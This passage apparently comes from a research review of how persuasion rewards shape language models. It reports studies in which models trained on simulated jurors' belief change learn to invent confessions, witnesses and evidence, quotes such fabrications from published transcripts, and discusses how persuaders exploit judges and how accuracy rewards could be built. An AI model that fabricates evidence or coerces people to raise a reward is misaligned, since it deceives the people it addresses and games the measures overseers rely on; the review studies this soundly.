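| Most persuasive conditions | 22.1 | 29.7% | 6.6 | 15.5 |

In a later manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues give 22.5 claims and 30.0%, which makes 6.75 false claims and 15.75 accurate ones.

People in the most persuasive conversations therefore read about seven times as many false claims as average, but also more than three times as many accurate ones. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed and remembered. A quality reward based on the number of accurate claims would score these conversations far above average, despite nearly seven false claims in each. A reward based on the accuracy rate would score them below average, but a persuader could get the maximum score by stating a single fact that is sure to be accurate.

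### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive by telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could easily be chance (p = .157). The instruction to fabricate did not make this model more persuasive, but because it added so few inaccurate claims, the test is much weaker evidence about what a large increase would do.

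The researchers also tested whether, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims persuaded people more. They found no significant effect in any of the three experiments. Conditions with many claims also tend to have many false ones, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

The experiments with expert humans support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had been ignoring the false claims, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. People also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of false claims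 in a conversation barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' belief that the other party had lied or made things up.

This evidence suggests that more persuasive models make more false claims, even though false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A model therefore doesn't need falsehoods to persuade people. But a belief-change reward gives it no reason to avoid them, and inventing a study is often easier than recalling a real one.

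### Whether models run out of facts

Accuracy may fall because models that keep adding information use up the facts they know reliably and go on to weaker or less accurate material, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that took part in the first set of experiments.

A rough calculation is consistent with this. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. If we assume 10 claims at 78% accuracy under the other prompts and 25 at 62% under the information prompt, false claims rise from 2.2 to 9.5 per conversation. About 7 of the 15 additional claims would then be false, which is nearly half, compared with 22% of the first 10.

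The calculation assumes that the prompt did not change the first ten claims, which may be wrong. A model that has to supply evidence might make all its claims more specific, with percentages, dates and names of studies, and specific claims are easier to get wrong. "Collisions fell after the limit came in" is less likely to be false than "collisions fell by 23% in the first year". Asking a model for 5, 10 and 20 claims on the same issue, at the same level of detail, would help separate the two explanations. AISI left the question to future research, and nobody appears to have tested it yet.

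The reason accuracy falls would affect how to design a reward. If models run out of facts, a limit on the number of claims, or access to a search engine, should restore much of the accuracy. If the problem is false precision, a persuader could make just as many errors in a short message.

### Persuaders without facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested how well a model persuades without facts. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. In the standard version, belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told GPT-4 not to use evidence, counter-arguments or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points.

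Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate how well persuasion works without facts. In a second experiment, people who talked with an AI about an unrelated subject lowered their rating by 1.4 points, so perhaps only 2.4 of the 3.8 points came from persuasion. The persuading model used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead of facts, and these had little effect here. Because its instructions ruled out reasoning as well as evidence, the result does not show how much each contributes on its own.

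In another version, the model was told to inform people and not to persuade them, and belief fell by 11.6 points, about the same as in the standard version. In a third, it was told to be persuasive but keep its replies as short as possible. This halved their length and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. Belief fell by 13.8 points, so there was no sign that making fewer claims weakened the effect.

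If each claim added 0.30 points, the figure from the political experiments, the short version should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. It was instead an estimated 2.7 points more persuasive, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 6.9, so a loss of 2.6 points is unlikely, though a smaller loss is possible. The people in this study had explained in advance why they believed the theory, and the model could reply to those reasons. A few claims that answer those reasons may produce most of the persuasion, with further claims adding little. On political issues, a persuader often has fewer specific reasons to answer.

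### Persuaders limited to true claims

Forbidding false claims is less drastic than forbidding facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie in one experiment and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another. An AI model with web access checked the claims, and those that scored below 40 out of 100 counted as false.

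| Instructions to GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: belief change towards it | False claims | Arguing against the theory: belief change away from it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
| Only true claims | 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

Requiring the model to be truthful reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and had no statistically detectable effect on its power to argue against them. The same kind of fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the requirement mainly weakened the model when it argued for something false. The researchers recruited people separately for the two experiments, which makes the comparison less secure than one between randomly assigned groups, but the drop for conspiracy theories is too large for differences in recruitment to plausibly explain it.

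Part of that drop came from refusals. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory truthfully, it did not try to, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model followed the instruction, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its former effect. The theories it agreed to promote may have had more true facts in their favour, so the figure could be somewhat high for conspiracy theories in general.

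The experiment also suggests that running out of facts is not the whole reason for inaccuracy. GPT-4o made almost as many checkable claims about the theory per conversation when it could not lie (about 12.0) as when it could (about 12.6). When it was promoting theories, the share of false claims was three-quarters lower if it could not lie. At that number of claims, then, GPT-4o could usually have made true claims in place of false ones. It might still run out of facts at 22 or 25 claims, the level of the most persuasive political conversations.

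Costello and colleagues later tested four newer models, this time with explicit permission to invent evidence. While promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7% of the time and raised belief by 23.2 points. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 88.6% and 16.1 points, and for Grok 4 they were 82.1% and 20.9 points. Claude had the lowest rate of false claims of these three and was the most persuasive, which again suggests that making more false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive, though the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-5.2 had no instruction to be truthful, so OpenAI's training or safeguards must have made it so.

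Instructing a model to be truthful does not guarantee accuracy, so developers who want accurate claims also have to check them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for election candidates in three countries. The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that such inaccuracies can spread even when the models have explicit instructions to be truthful. They link the difference between the two sides to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

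Even a perfect check on individual claims would miss some deception, because a persuader can mislead people with true statements, which is known as paltering. An opponent of the 30 km/h limit could truthfully report that collisions on one street went up the year after its limit came in, and leave out that a nearby road closure had doubled the traffic. Costello and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to be truthful, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theory by 5.1 points. When it could lie, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation did. A judge that scores claims one at a time would score those conversations highly, so a quality reward also has to depend on whether the claims support the conclusion and whether the persuader has left out something that would change it.

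## Which tactics a belief-change reward teaches

Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Wei and colleagues trained persuaders on belief change over many updates and tracked the persuaders' tactics during training. The models became far more convincing, and by the end of training the smallest was inventing evidence in nearly every game against a sceptical juror.

### The Old Bailey game

The game comes from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) and draws on trial records from 1674 to 1913. Wei and colleagues used 1,221 of its cases. Each has a short background and a numbered list of evidence, some of which may help the defendant. The prosecutor sees the whole list, but the juror sees only the background and whatever the prosecutor presents. There is no defence lawyer. In each round, the prosecutor writes about 500 words, and the juror responds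 with its reasons, a verdict and an estimated probability of guilt. The prosecutor reads that response before writing again.

The prosecutor is told to make conviction as likely as possible and to be honest about what it presents, but the reward doesn't measure honesty. The juror is told that the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but that any evidence it does reveal "is always true". The stubborn juror is also told to demand overwhelming, specific and corroborated proof. This setting is unusually favorable to lying because the juror wants strong evidence, cannot check it, and has been told to trust it.

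The persuaders were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with GRPO for 100 updates on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror.

Fabrication is measurable in the game because the list of evidence is fixed and complete. If the prosecutor mentions a witness who is not on the list, the prosecutor made the witness up. In an argument about speed limits, by contrast, a fact-checker who cannot find a study has to decide whether the persuader invented it or the search missed it.

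Wei and colleagues found that a model asked only to spot fabricated evidence did so unreliably. They instead had the auditing model first match the prosecutor's claims to the numbered items, then list any specific new fact (a named person, object, document, date or number) that matched none of them. Far-fetched inferences, exaggerations of real items and remarks about missing evidence do not count as fabrications, and the auditor leaves out doubtful cases. These rules mostly keep the count low, but each invented fact counts separately, so one imaginary document with an author and a date could add several fabrications.

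### The 42 tactics

The auditor, the same Qwen model that played the juror, also checked each game for 42 persuasion tactics. Wei and colleagues classify 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned.

| Group | Misaligned tactics |
|---|---|
| Distortive | False information (inventing evidence), misrepresentation (distorting a real item), false promises, rumours |
| Coercive | Belief coercion (dictating the probability or verdict the juror should reach), procedural manipulation (such as misstating the burden of proof), authority impersonation (such as speaking for the court), threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement |

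The "aligned" tactics include evidence and logic, but also time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and playing to the receiver's existing beliefs, so the label does not mean well argued. A reward for argument quality would give no credit for most of these. Belief coercion, on the other hand, is broad enough to cover "I urge the court to convict", which an honest prosecutor might well say.

The list also doesn't include omitting information. The prosecutor may present only the evidence that points to guilt, so a persuader could mislead with true statements in all three rounds and still have no misaligned tactics counted. The number of misaligned tactics is therefore a rough measure of bad conduct, and the number of fabrications is a better one.

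### What changed in 100 updates

| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief change, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | About 1 | More than 6 |

The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so its belief can rise by at most 0.9. An average rise of 0.86 brings its belief in guilt to 0.96. The evidence must have been stronger in some of the 100 cases than in others, but with an average so close to 1, few of the weak cases can have ended much lower than the strong ones.

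The average number of distinct misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%, a much smaller increase than in fabrications. This measure counts each tactic once per game, so inventing six witnesses counts the same as inventing one. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most.

The juror's starting point also affected how often the model fabricated evidence. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model did so in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The real evidence is probably often enough to win over a juror who starts at 0.5, but convincing the stubborn juror takes proof that many of the cases do not contain.

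One of the published transcripts shows how this can happen. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor. In the first round, the trained 4-billion-parameter model argued mostly from real evidence, but it falsely claimed that only Gutteridge could get into the room where a constable found the clothes. The key was on the outside of the door. The juror moved to 0.45 and explained that it had seen no eyewitness testimony to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the model made up a confession, a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also made up surveillance video from a public house, although the collection's trials end in 1913, before such video existed.

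In another transcript, a forgery case, the 8-billion-parameter model had already brought the juror's belief to 0.92 before the final round. It then cited three numbered items of evidence that were not on the list and described, among other things, a forensic examiner's findings, bank records and a recorded confession. By this stage the model was fabricating evidence even when it could gain at most 0.08 in further reward.

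Wei and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate misconduct, so they are not typical, but they do show a risk in letting the persuader read the receiver's objections. The persuader needs the objections to answer them honestly, but it can also use them to decide what to fabricate.

The habit of fabricating claims carried over to two settings outside the training. In the first, a seller who knows the truth about up to five features of a house, such as whether it has a garage, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the second, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more claims in these games after the courtroom training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled. The house-selling result is better evidence because it covers 211 games, while the nutrition test has only 28, all built from the same five facts. A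 14-billion-parameter model trained on the courtroom cases showed a similar pattern to the smaller two, but these results don't show how a much larger model would behave.

### Which tactics go with high reward

To see which tactics the reward favours, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games in which the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models faced the stubborn juror. They used the ordinary prompt, a prompt that listed all the permitted and forbidden tactics, and prompts that told the model to use just one of the 42 tactics.

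A simple comparison of games with and without a tactic would be misleading. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some combinations of model and prompt are more persuasive whatever the tactic. The researchers therefore estimated an effect for each case and for each combination of model and prompt, and subtracted both:

adjusted belief = final belief − combination effect − case effect

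They adjusted each tactic in the same way, starting from 1 if the auditor found it in the game and 0 if not, and then correlated the two adjusted values. Suppose that, for a given case and prompt, the expected final belief is 0.70 and 40% of games contain an appeal to logic. A game that contains one and ends at 0.85 is then 0.6 above expectation on the tactic and 0.15 above on belief, which pushes the correlation up. (These numbers are invented.)

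Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly correlated with higher belief. Appeals to logic also correlated with higher belief, as did anchoring, which means setting an early reference point for later judgements. The persuader could use good arguments, and they did well, but the belief-change reward rewards all of these tactics alike.

These are correlations, and for some tactics the juror's belief may lead to the tactic instead of resulting from it. Belief coercion includes stating the probability the juror should hold, and a prosecutor is more likely to state a high probability once the juror is nearly convinced. In the forgery case, the model claimed at least 98% after the juror had reported 0.92. Tactics also tend to appear together. If a persuader often follows an invented confession with a false statement about the burden of proof, both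 will correlate with belief even if only the confession affects the juror.

Comparing the average final belief across the 42 single-tactic prompts would have given better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers assigned those tactics themselves. Their correlations exclude this comparison if the adjustment treats each of these prompts as a separate combination.

GRPO also can't easily separate the effects of different tactics, because it gives the whole game one score. A line such as "I urge you to update your belief" can become more common during training because it repeatedly appears beside fabricated evidence that persuaded the juror. So the rise in coercive language does not prove that coercion changed the juror's belief.

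This is in some tension with the experiments on people, in which conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The difference may be how many true facts are available. A model arguing about a political issue has plenty, so it can replace a false claim with a true one without losing much persuasiveness. The prosecutor has only a few, and an invented confession is stronger than most of them. This would fit the results of Costello and colleagues, whose truthfulness requirement weakened GPT-4o mainly when it argued for something false. If this is right, a belief-change reward will encourage fabrication most where the persuader has a weak case.

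### Lying, or failing to notice

When a persuader presents a made-up witness, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model can detect that the witness is not in the evidence, and hallucination if it cannot. The two may need different remedies, because a reward for honesty could discourage deception but would do less for a model that cannot detect which of its claims are made up.

To separate them, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at three stages: before training, after 50 updates and after 100. They then asked each version of the model, in two ways, whether the claims were true facts about the case. In the direct version, they gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they returned it to the trial just before the point where the fabrication had appeared, and a judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully.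 They counted an error whenever the model accepted a fabricated claim as true.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as fabrications, which is consistent with the surveillance video. But models with more training accepted the same claims as true more often. All versions made more errors during the trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is not deliberate, and that training for persuasion makes models worse at noticing it.

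The conclusion that fabrication is sometimes unintentional seems reasonable, but the evidence that recognition gets worse is weaker. This test contained no true claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would show the same rise in errors. Training for 100 updates to argue for the prosecution might well have that effect. In the courtroom version, a model still playing the prosecutor also has a reason to say that its evidence is genuine, so a wrong answer could be a lie rather than a failure of recognition. Errors in the direct version are better evidence of hallucination.

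Some of the test claims may also not count as fabrications under the auditor's instructions, which exclude statements about what is missing from the evidence. The example Wei and colleagues print, from a murder trial that followed rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, is the claim that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night in question.

When a persuader judges its own latest fabrications, the two trends work against each other, because the fabrications are easier to detect but the persuader is worse at detecting them. Even after the researchers trained models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, the models used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

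### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a related reward and found much smaller changes. Its models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and picked one. The model then trained on the message that most of them preferred. The study didn't measure beliefs before and after, so it rewarded winning a choice and not strictly changing beliefs. Like a belief-change reward, though, this reward doesn't depend on how the message won.

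In a second version of the training, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what audience members had said about the messages. The table gives the results for that version. For each task, GPT-4o checked the messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for problems by comparing them with the source material.

| Task | Model (both 8 billion parameters) | Win rate against the untrained model | Share of messages with a problem, before → after |
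|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3 | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama 3.1 | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3 | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen3 | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
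| Social media | Llama 3.1 | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten problem rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was the disinformation rate in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular. A model evidently did not always have to be less accurate to win over this audience.

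The abstract makes the effects sound larger. Its 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen3's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism.

El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate with simulated buyers. This is evidence that training on a simulated audience can work on a real one. It does not show that people rewarded deception, because misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain very little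 of the gain of about six points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, and the misrepresentation looks like a by-product.

The smaller problem rates are also hard to measure. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on only 20 messages for each type of problem. A sample that small could easily miss a 1% false alarm rate, which would be enough to explain most of the misrepresentation that GPT-4o flagged in Qwen3's pitches.

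The choice of audience affected what the models learned. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence instead of by biographies. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, both relative to the untrained models. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. A developer who tested for side effects with only one simulated audience could miss some of them.

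The far larger effect in the Old Bailey game probably has several causes. El and Zou's models trained on the better of two messages, which is mild pressure because choosing between two candidates produces a divergence of at most 0.19 nats, by the formula for best-of-k selection. They also went through their training data only once, while Wei and colleagues' persuaders went through 100 updates, each building on the last. Finally, the juror in the Old Bailey game asked for decisive proof and believed whatever it received, while El and Zou's audience only had to prefer one message to another.

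### What simulated receivers can still show

Both sets of experiments used language models as receivers and auditors, and Wei and colleagues used the same model for both roles. A quirk of that model could therefore affect both the reward and the measurement. For example, if the model is unusually sensitive to commanding language, it might be more easily swayed by such language as a receiver and quicker to label it coercion as an auditor.

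To check the auditor, Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts (Cohen's κ = 0.81), but they saw the auditor's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The games came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics. None came from a model trained on belief change alone, so people never systematically checked the audits behind the main result. The rise in fabrications is still hard to dismiss as an auditing error, because the count went from about one per game to more than six and the published transcripts contain inventions that anyone can check against the evidence list.

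The juror is the larger weakness, because its judgments determine which tactics earn reward. Chen and colleagues found that models became harder to persuade when they judged an exchange as outside observers, and that the size of this change depended on the persuasion strategy. The wording of a juror's prompt could therefore alter which tactics a persuader learns. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in its title. A receiver that gives up true beliefs easily will reward a persuader for arguing against them.

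Real jurors would probably react differently to some of the invented evidence, and might dismiss a surveillance video in a Victorian courtroom. El and Zou suggest that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. So developers cannot tell from these experiments how much an invented confession would change a person's beliefs, or whether training on people's belief change would produce six fabrications per game.

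The evidence that the trained models fabricate is much better than the evidence on whether people would believe the false claims. The models kept making such claims in conversations about houses and diets, though nobody had rewarded them for lying and their instructions in court had told them to be honest. A developer who trains a persuader on the belief change of a simulated receiver that cannot check facts should expect it to make facts up, even if the people who later talk to it are harder to fool.

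## Building a reward for argument quality

In the Old Bailey game, an invented confession earned reward because the juror believed it. A judge with the list of evidence could see that the confession was not on it and give the message a lower score, however convinced the juror was. The main reason to reward argument quality is that the score does not depend on the receiver's weaknesses. It also rewards the persuader for giving reasons that a receiver could check, such as figures from a named study, even if no receiver does. The developer also doesn't need thousands of human receivers or a simulated one that may react differently from people.

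The score depends on the judge instead, and a persuader can learn to exploit a judge too. To build the reward, a developer has to choose the criteria, decide who applies them and what the judge can look up, and turn the marks into one number.

### Which criteria

The standard account of argument quality comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They combined theories from logic, rhetoric and the study of debate into 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions and eleven subdimensions of those three. Three experts then rated 320 arguments on all 15.

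| Main dimension | Parts |
|---|---|
| Cogency: the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion | Local acceptability (the audience could rationally believe each premise), local relevance (each premise supports the conclusion), local sufficiency (together the premises are enough) |
| Effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
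| Reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve a disagreement | Global acceptability (the whole audience would accept the arguments and the way they are put), global relevance (they help people reach a conclusion), global sufficiency (they answer the objections) |

A quality reward leaves out effectiveness because effectiveness is itself persuasion. But a judge asked for "overall quality" may still count it, and the developer cannot see how much. Theorists have not settled whether effectiveness is part of quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote an old question about whether a strong argument is one that wins over its audience or one that ought to. Wachsmuth's lecture slides, *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, separate quality in theory (cogency and reasonableness) from quality in practice (the effect on people).

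A rubric that leaves out effectiveness can still depend on the audience. Local acceptability is about what the audience could believe, and Wachsmuth and colleagues explain that theorists use it in place of truth because truth is often unclear. A false claim could pass if it fits what the audience already knows, so a quality reward also needs a fact check. Clarity is worth keeping even though it comes under effectiveness, because nobody can check a vague claim.

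General criteria like these also need adapting to each topic. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. The model did worse when trained with a fixed list of items such as "response contains correct information" than with criteria written for each question, because the fixed list missed what each question required. For the speed limit, a specific criterion might be that the collision figures come from residential streets, not motorways.

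Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question. They compared several sources of reward on 1,000 medical conversations.

| Reward used in training | Score on the medical test |
|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One rating, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
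| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test used rubrics, which probably favoured models trained on them. On multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by only about 7% in relative terms. Still, the results suggest a model can write good criteria if it has reliable material to work from. A question such as whether a city should lower its speed limit has no reference answer. The nearest equivalent is probably a file of the main evidence on both sides, which the developer would have to compile for each topic.

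### Who judges

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of about 20,000 questions per subject, or about 320,000 answers per subject to mark in a single pass. People cannot mark that many, so a model has to judge the answers and people have to check its judgments, although people often disagree with each other about arguments.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments written by language models. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same court case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance (Cohen's κ = 0.116).

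In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) found almost the same rate of agreement among 288 members of the public who compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two people agreed about a given pair 56.0% of the time. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, matched the majority's choice 72.0% of the time.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because the majority judgment of nearly 60 people varies much less than one person's. If each person sides with the majority with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.56 gives p ≈ 0.67, though the average p is lower if some pairs divide people more than others. GPT-5-mini was therefore about as good as a typical reader at matching the majority, or slightly better. The comparison covered one topic and 50 pairs, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

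Both studies asked which argument was more persuasive, the question a quality reward should avoid. People might agree more on whether a premise is relevant or whether a source exists. According to *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), rating the standard dimensions of argument quality is difficult even for experts, though untrained online workers did it about as well.

Criteria that seem simple can also be hard to apply consistently. Suttle and Lillis asked two research assistants to count the separate arguments in 50 texts, and the assistants' counts matched for only one text. One assistant consistently split the texts more finely than the other. A rubric that gives credit for each additional reason would need a rule for where one reason ends and the next begins.

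Random disagreement does less harm in training than a consistent preference, because errors in both directions partly cancel over thousands of answers. A judge that always favours longer arguments will train the persuader to write longer ones. To account for this bias, Bamberger and colleagues included length in all their statistical models of the judges' scores. Such preferences also differ between models. When Suttle and Lillis had models decide court cases, all four Qwen judges sided more often with the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro sided more often with the one who made fewer.

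There is some evidence that model judges respond to substance. Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue both sides of a case, and gave one side a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The advantage was usually small, and the eight tests are not independent because the judges read the same texts, so the result shows only that content has some effect on the judges' decisions.

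A developer can also ask the judge to compare answers instead of scoring each one. Wachsmuth notes that comparing is often much easier. But comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, and the order in which the judge reads the answers may affect the result. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of two opposing arguments, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The lower rates could be ordinary randomness, since those judges also varied from run to run when they read no arguments, but the judge with the highest rate was close to guessing.

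Marking each answer separately against a rubric avoids this problem. It also helps weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric made every judge model they tested more accurate at telling an approved medical answer from a deliberately altered one, and the smallest judges improved most.

### What the judge needs to see

Evidence use, accuracy and fallacies each require different information to assess. A judge that sees only the message can assess whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it cannot tell a real study from an invented one.

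To score the use of evidence, the judge needs the cited passage and must decide whether it supports the claim. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, tested this on scientific papers. When a passage was already known to be relevant, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said whether it supported or refuted the claim about 86% of the time. If errors are independent, a judge with that accuracy would get all three citations in message A right only about 64% of the time.

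Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also asked models to pick out relevant sentences, and o3 was right 99.0% of the time. But almost every sentence in the test was irrelevant, and one small model scored 99.5%, apparently by answering "irrelevant" every time. On F1, which here gives the rare categories as much weight as the common one, o3 scored only 49.8 out of 100. Newer models probably do better at both tasks, but a developer who wants to measure a judge's accuracy should still use a test with plenty of both relevant and irrelevant passages.

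Checking accuracy requires a source outside the message, such as a fixed list of evidence or a search engine. The search-equipped checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used tracked professional fact-checkers' judgments fairly closely. Without a source, a judge can only assess whether a claim sounds plausible, and well-written fabrications sound plausible too. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot check whether claims are made up because it has no search tool.

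If each of 16 answers makes 12 claims, checking every claim takes 192 checks per prompt, although the judge can store results for claims that recur. Checking a random sample takes less compute. Four of Message B's twelve claims are false, so checking three at random would catch at least one false claim about 75% of the time.

The developer also has to decide how to score claims the judge can neither confirm nor refute. Counting them as true rewards fabrications that are hard to trace, while counting them as false punishes obscure facts. A stricter rule gives credit only for claims whose source the judge can open. This favours well-documented topics, but it fits the purpose of the reward, since a receiver could not check the other claims either.

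To detect fallacies, the judge needs the reasoning and sometimes the other side's words. It cannot recognise a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's position, without knowing the real position. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check whether arguments contained the fallacy they were meant to contain. Its verdicts matched a panel of five experts' more than 95% of the time. Judging ordinary messages is harder because the judge doesn't know in advance which fallacy to look for or whether there is one.

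Dividing fallacy classification into small questions seems to help. *Follow My Lead* (2025) turned descriptions of fallacies into series of yes-or-no steps, which substantially improved classification by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But many test sets consist of short, clear examples. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) drew its patterns from one such set and acknowledges that the set doesn't cover the full range of fallacies. High scores on textbook cases may therefore overstate how well a judge would do on a 500-word argument.

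A judge may also fall for a fallacy. Shen and colleagues chose factual questions that a model answered correctly, even after it was shown a bare false claim. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. A typical argument was that because sand is mostly silicon dioxide, silicon must be the most common element in the Earth's crust. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer about 90% of the time, GPT-4 71% and the smallest Llama 3.1 model 45%. The Llama models were most vulnerable to straw men and to equivocation, which uses one word in two senses.

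These models are now old. The arguments used made-up facts as well as bad reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But a quality judge has to resist both, which is another reason to let it look things up instead of relying on memory.

Fallacies also overlap with the other criteria. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite the view that every fallacy violates some dimension of a good argument. A hasty generalisation, for instance, has insufficient premises. A rubric with criteria for both sufficiency and hasty generalisation penalises the same flaw twice, so the developer should include both only if the flaw deserves the extra weight.

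### Turning marks into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that meeting any criterion raises the score.

A rubric can instead subtract points for faults:

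quality reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … − v₁f₁ − v₂f₂ − …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

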